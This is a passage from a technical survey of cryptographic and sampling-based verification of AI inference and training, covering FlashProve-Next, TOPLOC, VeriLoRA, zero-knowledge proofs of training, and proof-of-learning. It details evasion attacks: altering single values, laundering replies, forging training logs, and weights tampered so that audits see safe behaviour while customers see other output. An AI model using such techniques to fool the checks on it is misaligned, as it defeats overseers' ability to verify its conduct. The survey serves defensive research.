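The reference value is the circuit's exact real-number output, so the verifier doesn't need to know which kernel or batch size the prover used. But a bf16 run of a deep network may be too far from that value for the verifier to accept. A prover could instead certify a more precise calculation, but when two tokens are nearly tied, that calculation might pick a different token from the one the customer received. The circuits also contain only additions and multiplications, so softmax would need a polynomial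 substitute. Keeping the weights secret is also difficult. Bitan and colleagues leave open how to build a polynomial commitment that tolerates approximation, and the zero-knowledge version by Das and colleagues requires messages at least about as long as the witness, which here includes all the weights.

### Opening random parts of the trace

A prover can also run the model as usual, commit to the whole trace, and prove only the parts that the verifier then picks at random. Suppose a share f of the parts is wrong. One random part is correct with probability 1 − f, so k independent picks are all correct with probability (1 − f)ᵏ. The verifier catches the prover with probability

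1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

| Share wrong, f | Chance of catching it with 10 samples | With 100 samples | Samples for a 99% chance | Samples for a 2⁻⁴⁰ chance of missing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.9% | All but about 1 in 10³⁰ | 7 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 65% | 99.997% | 44 | 264 |
| 0.01 | 9.6% | 63% | 459 | 2,759 |

The formula does not depend on the length of the computation, so short and long runs need the same number of samples. But sampling gives little protection against a prover who changes only a few values, and this can be enough to change a neural network's answer.

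In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the verifier checks a random path through the computation. It picks a random output value, checks that it follows from its inputs and the committed weights, then picks one of those inputs at random and repeats the check until it reaches the prompt. The researchers first tried checking single random activations, but this worked badly because related models differ mostly in their late layers, so a random check in an early layer usually passes.

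Committing to the trace of Llama-2-7B, a Meta model with seven billion weights, took 5.8 milliseconds. The proof is about 3.4 megabytes and takes 12.44 milliseconds to check. On the same machine, zkLLM took 388.3 seconds to produce its proof and 2.36 seconds to check it, but its proof is only 183 kilobytes and covers every step.

The guarantee is correspondingly weaker. Anchuri and colleagues argue that the path test detects a server that runs a different model and commits to that model's real trace. In their tests, the activations of the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B differed on every path. They also tried to forge traces by numerical optimization, and none of about 3.5 million paths through the forgeries came close to passing. But a server could run the right model and then change one value, for instance by raising the final score of the token it wants. In a layer with 4,096 values,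 a random path has a 1/4,096 chance of including the changed value. By the formula above, a 99% chance of detection would take about 19,000 paths. Anchuri and colleagues leave this kind of attack on language models as an open problem. Their proofs also reveal some of the weights, and the protocol needs a live verifier.

FlashProve-Next is meant to work without either condition. Each sample is a block of the computation, such as one matrix multiplication. A zero-knowledge proof shows that the block's committed output is close enough to what its committed inputs should give. Since every block starts from the inputs the GPU actually used, rounding errors don't accumulate from layer to layer.

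Song shows that no fixed tolerance is right for every block. In the sum 256 + 1 − 256, an honest GPU may return 0 when the exact answer is 1, an error of 100%. The allowed error therefore depends on the sizes of the numbers in the sum, which total 513 here. With a rounding error of 2⁻⁸, a difference of about 2 is allowed. The provider commits in advance to rounding limits for each type of operation, and these must be below a public maximum so that it can't choose very loose ones. In tests on five models, Song found no false rejections in about 3.8 million checks.

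The samples come from three separate pools: the computation on the prompt, the computation for the generated tokens, and the choice of each token. With a single pool, a long prompt could hide cheating on a short reply. If the prompt has 10,000 tokens and the reply has 500, the reply accounts for only about 5% of the computation, so a provider could generate all of it with a model that takes less compute and still do 95% of the work correctly.

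To stay within Song's error limit of 2⁻⁴⁰ over 2⁶⁴ private attempts, the chance of passing on one attempt must be about 2⁻¹⁰⁵. If half of a pool is wrong, this takes 105 samples per pool, or 315 for the three pools.

The default threshold is one half, so the certified claim remains true even if just under half of the committed cost in a pool is wrong. Song warns that a provider could skip this much on every reply and still pass. Passing gets harder as the wrong share approaches the threshold. With 10% of a pool wrong, about one attempt in 64,000 gets through 105 samples, and a provider that can retry in private could easily make that many attempts. With 40% wrong, it takes about 2⁷⁷ attempts, too many to make for every reply. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 raises the number of samples to 615, and 0.2 raises it to 981. A threshold of 0.1 requires 2,073 samples and raises the proving cost to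 about 6.6 times the default. Song defends the default by arguing that common cheats are crude. For example, sending a request to a smaller model makes every block wrong. Mixing two models within a reply requires keeping both in memory and saves at most half of the cost.

Sampling can also miss a computation in which each block is correct but the whole makes no sense. Any matrix times a list of zeros is zero, so a block whose inputs and outputs are all zeros passes the check. Song found that a provider could skip half the layers this way and save 38% of the computation, with only about 0.01% of the computation counted as wrong. FlashProve-Next now also counts a block as wrong if any of the few steps that feed into it is faulty. This catches the skipped layers, but not a provider that zeroes the prompt's activations from an early layer onward. Song estimates that in an 80-layer model this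 could save about 70% of the work on the prompt, with only about 4% of the computation counted as wrong. Nobody has measured how it affects the answers. Song leaves the attack out of scope because only someone targeting this particular proof system would use it. That is reasonable if the provider is a company trying to cut costs, but less so if it is a state trying to evade a treaty.

So far the system has mostly run on small models. With 153 samples and a random seed supplied from outside, a proof for a model with 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds on one GPU. Song's test on a model with four billion weights used only a few samples.

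### Running the computation again

A verifier that has the weights can check a reply by repeating the computation, provided it knows how much honest results vary. In TOPLOC, the provider records the last layer's 128 largest activations every 32 tokens, encoding their positions and values as the coefficients of a polynomial in 258 bytes. The verifier runs the finished text through the model in one pass, which is much faster than generating it token by token, and compares its own activations with the provider's records.

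The scheme uses the largest activations because rounding affects them least. In a test with Llama-3.1-8B, the exponent, which gives a number's rough size, matched for 99.5% of the 128 largest activations but only 91.5% of all activations. The verifier accepts a record if the number of mismatched exponents and the average and median errors in the remaining digits all stay below fixed limits. The records passed when the provider and verifier used different GPUs, different attention kernels or different ways of splitting the model.

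However, a matching record doesn't show that the model wrote the text. A provider could generate the reply with a cheap model, run it once through the advertised model, and record genuine activations. Song calls this laundering. Preventing it requires a separate check on how the provider chose the tokens. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which describes training a reasoning model on computers that strangers contribute, combines TOPLOC with a check on sampling. Auditing can be up to 100 times faster than generating the text. Validators can also check batches at random, since contributors don't know which ones will be checked and lose rewards if a batch fails.

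*DiFR* (2025) offers two tests. Token-DiFR checks the chosen tokens and requires the verifier to use the provider's random seed. It needs no changes to the serving software, but it takes 5,000 to 10,000 tokens to detect a wrong setup reliably, and at that size the result applies only to the batch as a whole. Activation-DiFR checks activations and doesn't need the seed. It can detect slightly coarser rounding from as little as one token. Running both would check the model and the sampling.

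Pal and colleagues let a customer verify a provider's computation without holding the model's weights. The customer hides three test tokens at random positions in an encrypted prompt, and the provider runs the model without being able to read the prompt. The customer then compares the scores for the test tokens with a table that a trusted party prepared from the public weights. The provider can't tell which tokens are tests, so it risks being caught if it skips a large part of the prompt, but leaving out a single token would usually go unnoticed. This kind of private computation is slow.

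In *refereed delegation*, the verifier gives the same computation to at least two provers and settles any disagreement between them. Each prover records a hash of its state after every step. If the final results differ, the verifier asks for both hashes at the midpoint. If these match, the dispute lies in the second half; otherwise, it lies in the first. The verifier keeps halving until it reaches one step where the provers agree on the input but not on the output, then computes that step itself. For a trillion steps, this takes 40 rounds of halving.

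This procedure can't use tolerances, because two honest provers with different GPUs would produce different hashes almost immediately. *Verde* (2025), which applies the method to machine learning, including training, uses a library called RepOps to make the arithmetic reproducible. The procedure also needs at least one honest prover. If all of them cheat in the same way, no dispute arises for the referee to check. Hiring several companies isn't enough if they collude or share a fault, for example because they all rent the same data center. The provers must be paid for the computation and for answering the referee.

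### Who can rely on the result

| Method | What can get through | What the verifier needs | Who can rely on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate sum-check and GKR | Outputs within Δ of the exact value | A live conversation, and the weights or very long messages | The verifier who chose the challenges |
| Random paths (Anchuri and colleagues) | Changes to a few values | A live conversation and a commitment to the weights | The verifier who chose the path |
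| FlashProve-Next | Errors below the threshold, and attacks aimed at its local checks | The published commitment and the proof | Anyone |
| TOPLOC and DiFR | Changes smaller than normal variation | The weights and the full text, plus the seed for Token-DiFR | The verifier, and anyone who trusts it |
| Verde | A cheat that every prover shares | Several provers with the weights, at least one honest | Anyone who trusts one of the provers |

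Of these designs, only FlashProve-Next is meant for customers of a closed model, who have neither the weights nor the hidden prompt. An evaluator with access to the weights can get stronger evidence from re-execution with much less computation, but everyone else then has to trust the evaluator's report. Refereed delegation relies on provers with opposing interests. Rival governments could fill that role, but each would need the other's weights, which neither is likely to hand over.

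Song cites work showing that someone who tampers with a model's weights can make ordinary rounding differences between two systems produce different outputs. An auditor who tests such a model on one machine could see safe behavior while customers on another see something else, even though both runs are within the allowed error.

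## Cryptographic proofs of training

A proof of inference starts from committed weights and doesn't show where they came from. Every inference proof would still pass if the developer had trained the weights on data it had promised to exclude, used ten times the computing power it declared, or copied the weights from a competitor. *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg, Goel and colleagues, 2023) defined a certificate for the training itself, called a *zero-knowledge proof of training* (zkPoT). Its examples are a lender accused of neglecting fairness when it trained its credit model, and a company that wants to show it trained its own model and didn't steal it.

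### The relation

In the version of Garg and colleagues, the prover claims to have a model that matches one commitment and a dataset that matches another, and claims that a stated algorithm produced the model from the dataset. Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues (2026), in *ZKBoost*, write this as a formal relation for one algorithm. For a neural network trained in T steps, write D for the dataset, θ₀ to θ_T for the checkpoints, and C_D, C₀ and C_T for the public commitments to the data, the initial weights and the final weights. The statement also needs a seed s. The relation R returns 1 if all of these hold:

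- D, θ₀ and θ_T match their commitments.
- θ₀ = Init(s), so the initial weights come from the seed.
- Bₜ = Batch(D, s, t) for every step t, so the seed also picks each batch.
- θₜ₊₁ = Step(θₜ, Bₜ) for every step t.

Without the condition on θ₀, a developer could start from a model it had trained elsewhere and declare only the last part of the training. The condition on batches prevents it from repeating some examples and never using others. To prove the batches, the prover opens the data commitment at the positions that the seed determines. If the developer chooses the seed freely, it can train a small model a hundred times with different seeds and publish the version whose behavior it prefers, and the relation will still hold. An auditor can prevent this by supplying part of the seed after the developer has committed to the data.

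Later proofs can reuse the same commitments. An inference proof that uses C_T connects a reply to the training run, and a developer can prove that C_D contains a particular example. Allen and colleagues describe ZkAudit, a two-stage system. The developer first proves that the committed weights came from training on the committed data. Auditors can later ask for the value of any function of those weights and data.

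### What a gradient step adds

Suppose a layer multiplies its input X by its weights W to get Y = XW. In the backward pass, the layer receives a matrix G that describes how the loss would change with each entry of Y. It computes GWᵀ, which it passes to the previous layer, and XᵀG, the gradient for its weights. Training therefore takes three matrix products where the forward pass alone takes one. Sum-check can handle all three, but the prover also needs lookups for the derivatives of the nonlinear functions and has to keep or recompute the forward activations.

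The weight update gives the prover extra work for every weight. The optimizers used for language models keep running averages for each weight and divide by a square root, and neither operation is plain field arithmetic. The prover must then commit to the new weights, while an inference prover can reuse one commitment for millions of requests.

Rounding is a bigger problem in training than in inference, because each step starts from the previous step's rounded result. If an integer surrogate stores weights as multiples of 1/256, it rounds an update of 0.001 to zero. After a hundred such updates in the same direction, the floating-point weight has moved by 0.1, while the surrogate's is unchanged. Storing the weights more precisely fixes this example, but smaller differences still change the next gradient. The two runs would therefore end at different weights, so a developer can't train in floating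 point and then prove the surrogate's run. It has to train in the surrogate's arithmetic from the start. Melissaris and colleagues did this for XGBoost, a widely used method that builds many small decision trees. Their fixed-point version came within 1% of the original's accuracy.

The chance of accepting a false proof also grows with the number of training steps. If it is 2⁻¹⁰⁰ for each step's proof, it can reach about 2⁻⁸⁰ over a million steps.

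### Recursion

If the prover makes a separate proof for every step, the verifier's work grows with the length of the run. A million proofs of one megabyte each would take up a terabyte, and checking them at a tenth of a second each would take more than a day. *Incrementally verifiable computation* replaces them with one proof of constant size. Let Cₜ be the commitment to the weights and the optimizer's running averages after step t.

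1. The prover takes the first step and produces a proof π₁ that one correct step leads from C₀ to C₁.
2. It takes the second step. The new proof π₂ covers two claims at once: that one correct step leads from C₁ to C₂, and that the prover holds a proof π₁ which the verifier would accept.
3. To prove the claim about π₁, the prover writes the verifier's own checks as a circuit and runs them on π₁ as part of the witness.
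4. The prover deletes π₁, and continues in the same way. Each πₜ₊₁ covers step t + 1 and the validity of πₜ.

At the end, the verifier checks only π_T. If π_T is valid, the last step was correct and the prover held a valid proof for all the earlier steps. That proof covered its own last step and the proof before it, and so on back to C₀. Every proof in the chain covers one training step and one run of the verifier, so proof length does not grow with the number of steps. The prover also does not need to fix the number of steps in advance.

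Recursion adds little work only if the verifier's checks are much smaller than a training step. If a step needs a billion gates and the checks need ten million, recursion adds 1%. *Folding* reduces this overhead further by merging the old proof's claims with the new ones instead of checking the old proof in full. For example, the claims f(r) = v and g(r) = w become the single claim that f + βg takes the value v + βw at r, for a random β, and the prover proves only the last merged claim in full. Once the checkpoints exist, eight machines can also prove eight steps in parallel, and further proofs can combine the results in pairs until one proof is left.

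The prover must still prove every step. The security argument is also weaker for a long chain than for a single proof. It uses the extractor, the procedure that recovers a witness from a successful prover, at every link, and in the standard analysis the extractor's running time can multiply each time. The theorems therefore cover only short chains, and designers assume that long ones are also secure.

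### From logistic regression to deep networks

Garg and colleagues proved the training of a logistic regression on 262,144 records with 1,024 features each. A logistic regression predicts a yes-or-no answer from a weighted sum of input features. They combined succinct proofs with *MPC-in-the-head*. In secure multiparty computation (MPC), several parties compute a result together, although each sees only a random-looking share of the data. In MPC-in-the-head, the prover simulates all the parties and commits to what each one saw. The verifier asks to see the records of a few parties and checks that they behaved correctly. This handles rounding with little computation, but the proof is as long as the computation being proved, so they replaced those parties' arithmetic with succinct proofs.

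Training took about 1 second in ordinary arithmetic and 11.5 seconds in the large field that the proof requires. The proof took 518 seconds, plus 3,690 seconds for data checks that the prover can reuse for other models. These times exclude a preparatory phase that was not benchmarked. The prover reads the computation from disk as needed, whereas an earlier attempt with a general proof system ran out of memory on a dataset of 2,000 points.

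Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *zkDL*, moved to deep networks with ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. For each input z, the prover commits to the absolute value z′ and a sign bit b, and shows that

z = z′(2b − 1), a = z′b, and g_z = g_a b,

where a is the output and g_a and g_z are the gradients on either side. For z = −3, z′ is 3 and b is 0, so the output is zero and no gradient passes back.

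Because the prover commits to the values on both sides of every ReLU, it can prove the layers in any order. It can stack 1,024 matrix products of the same shape, from any layers and training steps, into one table whose labels are ten bits longer. A single sum-check with about ten extra rounds then replaces 1,024 separate runs. The commitments still grow with the square root of the number of stacked products, and the prover must finish all the training steps in a stack before drawing the first challenge.

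*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas et al., 2024) presents Kaizen, which uses recursion instead. Kaizen proves each training step with a GKR-style protocol, and each proof also shows that the verifier would accept the previous one. Its prover is 43 times faster than a generic recursive prover and uses at least 224 times less memory. But proving one training step of VGG-11, an image classifier with 10 million weights, takes 22 minutes for a batch of 16 images. One pass over 50,000 images is 3,125 steps, so the proof would take about 48 days. *SUMMER* (Li and Fan, 2025) applies recursion to recurrent networks, which read text one character or word at a time.

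| System | What its authors trained | Prover time | Proof for the whole run | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Logistic regression, 1,024 features | About 70 minutes for the run, without the preparatory phase | Under 350 MB | About 27 s, without the preparatory phase |
| zkDL | 8-layer network, 10 million weights, batches of 64 | Under 1 s per step | Grows slowly with the number of steps | Grows slowly with the number of steps |
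| Kaizen | VGG-11, 10 million weights, batches of 16 | 22 minutes per step | 1.36 MB | 0.1 s |
| SUMMER | Recurrent network, 12 million weights | 70 s per step | 165 KB | 0.02 s |

zkDL's per-step time is about a thousand times shorter than Kaizen's, but the two systems were timed on different tasks. Kaizen was timed on VGG-11, a convolutional network that uses each weight many times per image, and its proofs also have to be easy to check inside a circuit.

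### Fine-tuning a language model

Full training changes every weight at every step. *Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune a finished model, freezes each large weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product BA is added to W. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the inner dimension of BA is 8, W has about 16.8 million entries, while A and B together have 65,536. Because the large matrices don't change, the prover can commit to them once.

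*VeriLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves fine-tuning steps for models with up to 13 billion weights. It trains adapters for only one of the attention matrices in each layer, using an update rule that keeps no running averages. Proving one step on a single training text takes 122 to 249 seconds, depending on the model. The proof covers the forward pass, the backward pass and the update, but not the earlier step of drawing the batch, so a developer could pick favorable examples.

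VeriLoRA has no recursion, so a run of T steps produces T sets of proofs. For the seven-billion-weight Llama-2, checking one step takes 2.2 seconds, twice the 1.1 seconds that Liao and colleagues measured for running the step without a proof. A verifier who had the weights and the data could check the run faster by repeating the fine-tuning. VeriLoRA is useful when the developer won't share them.

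Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, timed VeriLoRA again; Wang also worked on the original. For the same Llama-2 model, a proof took 38 seconds for a text of 64 tokens and 253 seconds for 2,048 tokens. Opening the commitment to the frozen weights took about 11.5 seconds at every length, but the time to open the intermediate values rose from 6.2 to 54.6 seconds. The paper also reports a fine-tuning system called VFT that folds its per-step proofs into one certificate for the whole run. VFT takes 17 to 31 seconds per step on two to four GPUs, and verification takes less than 0.2 seconds.

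### Scaling up to a frontier run

Developers rarely publish the size of their largest runs, so this estimate assumes a run with 200 billion active weights, 20 trillion tokens of training text and a million steps. It also assumes that the prover has 100,000 A100 GPUs, the type Xia and colleagues used. Finally, it assumes that proving time grows in proportion to the number of weights times the number of tokens, and that a LoRA step takes as long to prove as a full one.

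- Measured cost: 253 s ÷ (7 × 10⁹ weights × 2,048 tokens) ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹¹ GPU-seconds per weight and token.
- Size of the run: 2 × 10¹¹ weights × 2 × 10¹³ tokens = 4 × 10²⁴.
- Proving time: 4 × 10²⁴ × 1.8 × 10⁻¹¹ ≈ 7 × 10¹³ GPU-seconds, or about 2.2 million GPU-years.
- On 100,000 GPUs: about 22 years.

Training takes about six operations per weight per token, because each of the three matrix products needs a multiplication and an addition. The total is 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, which the same GPUs would finish in about 22 days at 40% of their peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second. Generating the proof would take roughly 370 times as long.

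The true figure is probably higher, because a full step has gradients and updates for every weight and the estimate leaves out recursion. Liao and colleagues needed 232 seconds to commit to the seven billion weights of Llama-2, which scales to about 1.8 GPU-hours for 200 billion weights. Making a million new commitments to the weights would take about 210 GPU-years, a tiny share of the total, because each step processes 20 million tokens.

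Xia and colleagues report a much larger slowdown of 11,100 times at 2,048 tokens, which would turn the 22 days into almost 700 years. Their ratio implies that the ordinary step took 0.023 seconds. An A100 at peak speed needs at least 0.09 seconds for the forward pass alone, so the baseline can't be a full step of the whole model. If the timed proof omitted the same part, though, the estimate of 22 years is far too low.

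A faster prover would help, but perhaps not enough. FlashProve and Sable take 50 to 94 times as long as ordinary inference. A training prover with the same overhead, which nobody has built, would still need three to six years on these GPUs.

### Certifying the result instead of the run

In zkLLMPoT, Liang and colleagues avoid the cost of the steps by leaving them out. Despite the system's name, the relation it proves is

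v = L(f_θ(S)),

where θ stands for the committed weights, f_θ for the model's forward pass, S for texts that the auditor chose after the commitment, and L for an agreed objective such as the loss. The auditor accepts if v falls within an agreed range. The training data, the initial weights, the seed and the optimizer do not appear in the relation. A developer that had trained on forbidden data, or had simply downloaded the model, could prove the same statement. Liang and colleagues acknowledge this, and warn against reading the certificate as a guarantee of where a model came from.

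The reported proving time is 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for 13 billion, on texts of 512 tokens. These figures are sums of separate benchmarks for the model's operations, some of them interpolated, so nobody has timed a complete proof. Verification takes less than half a second.

Such a proof can support a claim about what training achieved. Liang and colleagues cite published results in which further training on biomedical text lowered a model's loss on such text from 1.32 to 0.99. An auditor with fresh biomedical texts could confirm a drop of that size. The result depends heavily on which texts the auditor chooses, because this kind of training also raised the loss on the original kind of text from 1.19 to 1.63. The objective can also be the loss on one suspicious passage, where a very low value suggests that the model memorized it. A high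 value doesn't show that the developer left the passage out of the training data.

For some simpler models, a proof can check the finished model instead of the training run. Melissaris and colleagues do this for XGBoost. Given the finished trees and the committed data, their circuit checks that each split is the best one available and that each tree's predictions follow from the data. They prove that the circuit accepts a model if and only if the training algorithm would have produced it. This works because the data and the settings determine every choice the algorithm makes.

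Tan and colleagues (2025) use a looser condition, that the model lies close to the best possible one for the data. It applies to convex problems, in which the loss has no misleading low points, and regularized logistic regression is one of these. If the loss curves upward in every direction with a curvature of at least μ, its minimum θ* satisfies

‖θ − θ*‖ ≤ ‖∇L(θ)‖ / μ.

For example, the loss (θ − 3)² has its minimum at 3 and a curvature of 2. At θ = 3.01 the gradient is 0.02, so the bound puts the minimum within 0.01 of θ. The prover needs to prove only one gradient over the committed dataset, however many steps training took to reach θ. This evidence is better than a proof of the run in one way, because a developer would gain almost nothing by trying a hundred seeds when all the acceptable models lie close together.

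Neither method extends to large neural networks. Their loss isn't convex, so a small gradient doesn't mean the best model is nearby. Different seeds lead to very different weights, and developers usually stop training long before the gradient reaches zero.

A proof about the trained model is enough for some claims but not others. A bank that pays a contractor to fit a credit model to the bank's data wants the right model and has no reason to care how the contractor found it. A regulator that limits error rates for different groups can have the developer prove those rates on test cases the regulator chooses. A proof that a model is close to an optimum for its committed data also ties the model to that data, so it could support a rule about which data a developer may use.

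An agreement that limits the computation in a training run needs evidence about the run, because the resulting model's test scores alone do not reveal how much computation the developer used. A developer that used 10²⁶ operations where the limit was 10²⁵ could still prove the model's true scores. A ban on a training method also needs evidence about the run, unless the method leaves a reliable trace in the model's behavior. For large models, the developer would have to commit to the whole run and prove only some of its steps. Liao and colleagues describe an early design of this kind, VeriML, in which the provider commits to its intermediate states and later proves randomly chosen iterations. VeriML covers only linear models and shallow networks.

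## Proof of learning and how it was spoofed

When proving training steps cryptographically would take too much computation, a developer can still record them and let a verifier repeat some. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) presents a scheme based on this idea, intended for two uses. The first is helping a court decide which of two parties claiming to have trained the same model stole it. The second is giving a developer evidence that computers it doesn't control each did their share of the training.

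*Proof of learning* (PoL) needs no circuits and no integer surrogate. The developer trains on ordinary GPUs as usual and keeps a log.

### The log and the check

During training, the developer saves a checkpoint every k steps. For each step it also records which examples were in the batch, a hash of their contents, and settings such as the *learning rate*, the number that scales each weight update. It then encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it, signs it, and publishes it with a timestamp.

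The verifier checks the log as follows.

1. It tests the initial weights. If the developer says they were random, the verifier runs a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each layer, which estimates whether the values could plausibly have come from the stated random distribution. If training began from an existing model, the developer must supply a log for that model too.
2. For each *epoch*, meaning one pass through the training data, the verifier measures how far the weights moved between neighboring checkpoints and picks the Q largest moves.
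3. For each of these moves, it loads the earlier checkpoint, checks the data against the hashes, and repeats the k training steps.
4. It compares its result θ′ₜ₊ₖ with the logged checkpoint θₜ₊ₖ and rejects the log if the distance between them exceeds a tolerance δ.

The verifier checks the largest weight changes to catch a forgery in which a thief trains a fresh model briefly and then continues the log from stolen weights. Every interval in that log is genuine except the one where the two runs join. If the log had a checkpoint at every step of a 78,000-step run, a verifier that reran 200 random steps would find the join with probability 1/390. But the weights change at the join by about the distance between two unrelated models, far more than in a step of honest training, so checking the largest change in each epoch finds it.

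### The two claims behind the scheme

The scheme depends on two claims: honest runs reproduce within the tolerance, and faking a log takes at least as much work as training.

To test the first claim, Jia and colleagues trained two image classifiers, ResNet-20 on a set of small pictures called CIFAR-10 and the larger ResNet-50 on a similar but harder set called CIFAR-100. Each run had 200 epochs of 390 steps. They expressed every error as a fraction of a *reference distance*, the distance between two models trained independently by the same recipe.

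When they repeated single steps of the ResNet-20 run, the error was about 0.001. When they repeated the whole run from the same initial weights with the same batches, it was 0.955, so the copy ended up almost as far from the original as an unrelated model would be. Software settings that make GPU arithmetic more repeatable reduced this to 0.569, but they slowed training and lowered the model's accuracy by more than a percentage point. The checkpoints must therefore be close enough together that rounding differences can't build up. *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning* (2021), the team's plain-language account, sets the tolerance at about a hundredth of the reference distance.

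Closer checkpoints take more storage but reduce the computation needed for checking. With one checkpoint per epoch, checking one interval per epoch means repeating the whole run. With k = 100, the log has 780 checkpoints, and checking one interval per epoch means repeating 20,000 steps, or 26% of the training. The verifier also needs the data for the steps it repeats. With S steps per epoch and E epochs, the verifier sees any given example with probability 1 − (1 − Qk/S)ᴱ. Even if it repeats only one step per epoch, it sees about 40% of the dataset.

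For the second claim, Jia and colleagues considered a thief who has the final weights, the model's architecture and the training data, but not the seeds or the order of the batches. The thief could try to work backward, finding weights that one training step would turn into the stolen ones, then weights one step before those, and so on. Each backward step requires solving an equation that contains a gradient, so checking one candidate solution takes as much computation as a training step. In tests on a small digit classifier, the equation solver needed about ten times as many gradients as training did. Larger backward steps would have shortened the log, but the errors grew too fast. The resulting initial weights also failed the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether each layer looks freshly initialized. The test is strict enough that at least one layer fails after an average of seven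 honest training steps for ResNet-20 and one for ResNet-50.

Jia and colleagues conjectured that working backward always takes at least as much computation as training, but they knew of no way to prove it. Even if the conjecture is true, it covers only one way to forge a proof of learning, and the scheme is secure only if every way takes a lot of computation.

### Data that make false steps pass

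Five months later, *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) described a way to spoof a proof with less computation. An adversarial example is a picture altered too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a classifier give a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues altered training pictures in a similar way to control how a training step changes the weights.

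Their attack used slack in three parts of the check. The verifier repeats steps with whatever data the log supplies, without knowing what the data should be. It also accepts any result within δ. If a forger places neighboring checkpoints less than δ apart, the data only have to leave the weights almost unchanged. Such data are much easier to find than data that lead from one checkpoint to the next. On CIFAR-10, adjusting the data for a few rounds reduced the gradient from about 61 to 0.12. The test of the initial weights checks the distribution of values in a layer but not their positions, so the forger could draw random values and arrange them to lie as close as possible to the stolen weights.

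Zhang and colleagues counted 31 gradient computations for each false step and one for each honest step, so a fake saved work only if it had far fewer steps than the real run. A second version of the attack adjusted the data for 100 steps together. The table gives the lengths at which a fake passed and still took less time than training.

| Training data | Steps in the honest run | Fake steps, data adjusted step by step | Fake steps, data for 100 steps adjusted together |
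|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 78,000 | 1,000 to 4,000 | 1,000 to 6,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | 78,000 | 1,300 to 1,700 | 1,500 to 4,000 |
| Ten classes of ImageNet, a set of larger photographs | 20,200 | 500 to 3,000 | 500 to 18,000 |

The attack still worked when the owner trained on one half of CIFAR-10 and the forger used the other half, so the forger did not need the owner's images. The forger also finished sooner than the owner when it used the slowest of four GPUs and the owner used the fastest.

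Zhang and colleagues conclude that a verifier can't detect the fakes by demanding a minimum number of steps. Their results support this for ImageNet, where a fake could be almost as long as the real run. But on CIFAR-10, no successful fake had more than 6,000 steps, so a verifier who knew that training such a model takes tens of thousands of steps would have been suspicious.

### The reply from the scheme's authors

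In May 2022 several members of the original team responded in *Are adversarial examples against proof-of-learning adversarial?* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022). They found that even the honest runs in the attack paper had reproduction errors ten times smaller than those in their own runs. They had seen errors that small only when they created and checked a log on the same machine, and a real thief would not normally have access to the verifier's machine. They also objected that Zhang and colleagues had set k to 100, when the verifier is supposed to choose k. A longer interval requires a looser tolerance, and with k = 10 the attack failed on CIFAR-100.

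They admitted that the scheme had weaknesses but thought these were easy to fix. They suggested that the owner timestamp its log and publish only hashes of its data, which makes it harder for a thief to get material to alter.

Three months later, much of the same group published two attacks that were far cheaper than Zhang's.

### Fakes that need almost no training

In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) first tried to reproduce the earlier attack and found that it worked only at certain settings. They also timed Zhang's code and found that, if the forger adjusts the data ten times, each false step takes at least as much work as about 140 gradient computations, not 31.

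Their first attack needs no altered data. The verifier uses the learning rate recorded in the log for each step. If that rate is close to zero, repeating the steps barely moves the weights, whatever the data are. The verifier then compares the resulting weights with the next checkpoint, which the forger has placed less than δ away.

By a rough estimate, a forger can stay well within the tolerance. The starting weights and the stolen weights are about one reference distance apart. If the forger covers that distance in 780 equal moves, each is about 0.0013, compared with the tolerance of 0.008 that Fang and colleagues used in their tests. Saving checkpoints more often (a smaller k) doesn't help the verifier. Even with a checkpoint at every step, the tolerance must allow for honest errors of about 0.001, while each of the forger's 78,000 moves is only about 0.000013.

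The fake passed even when the verifier repeated every interval in the log. Fang and colleagues measured the compute needed to make it in *forward passes*. An honest training step takes about three, while the fake takes one per checkpoint, however many steps lie between checkpoints. The forger therefore needs little compute to make the log as long as an honest one, so its length gives no reason for suspicion.

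The second attack exploits the verifier's rule of checking the largest moves. A forger who knows Q can carry out Q genuine intervals in each epoch with a very high learning rate and invent the others. The genuine intervals produce the largest moves, so the verifier repeats only those, and they pass. In tests with Q = 5, the verifier never picked an invented interval. The forger does almost no training beyond the steps the verifier will repeat, so a predictable rule that saves the verifier work also saves the forger work. With Q = 5 and k = 10, the forger would train for 50 of the 390 steps in each epoch. Jia and colleagues foresaw this possibility in 2021 and suggested a larger Q, some random checks, or tests of the model at the checkpoints, since very high learning rates usually ruin its accuracy.

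### Which repairs hold

Some of the proposed repairs close a gap, while others only make forgery more expensive.

Choosing a smaller k stopped Zhang's attack on CIFAR-100, but it doesn't stop the attack that uses steps with a learning rate near zero. Hashing the data means Zhang's attack requires more computation, because the forger must prepare all the false data before filing the log, when it doesn't yet know which steps the verifier will repeat. Hashing doesn't affect the near-zero attack, which works with random numbers as data.

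A minimum learning rate would rule out the near-zero steps, but a forger could go back to altered data that produce almost no gradient, which takes more computation. Accuracy tests are easy to satisfy, since Zhang and colleagues made the accuracy of their false checkpoints rise much as it does in a real run.

Random selection closes the gap that the second attack used, as long as the verifier draws the intervals after the developer files the log. If 87% of the intervals are false, ten random picks miss all of them about once in a billion tries. The verifier should still check the largest moves, because random picks would usually miss a single join. But random selection only helps if a false interval fails when the verifier repeats it, which depends on the tolerance.

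Fang and colleagues therefore replaced the fixed tolerance with one that shrinks with the step. Let g be the change in the weights that the log records over an interval, and g′ the change that the verifier gets. The verifier accepts if

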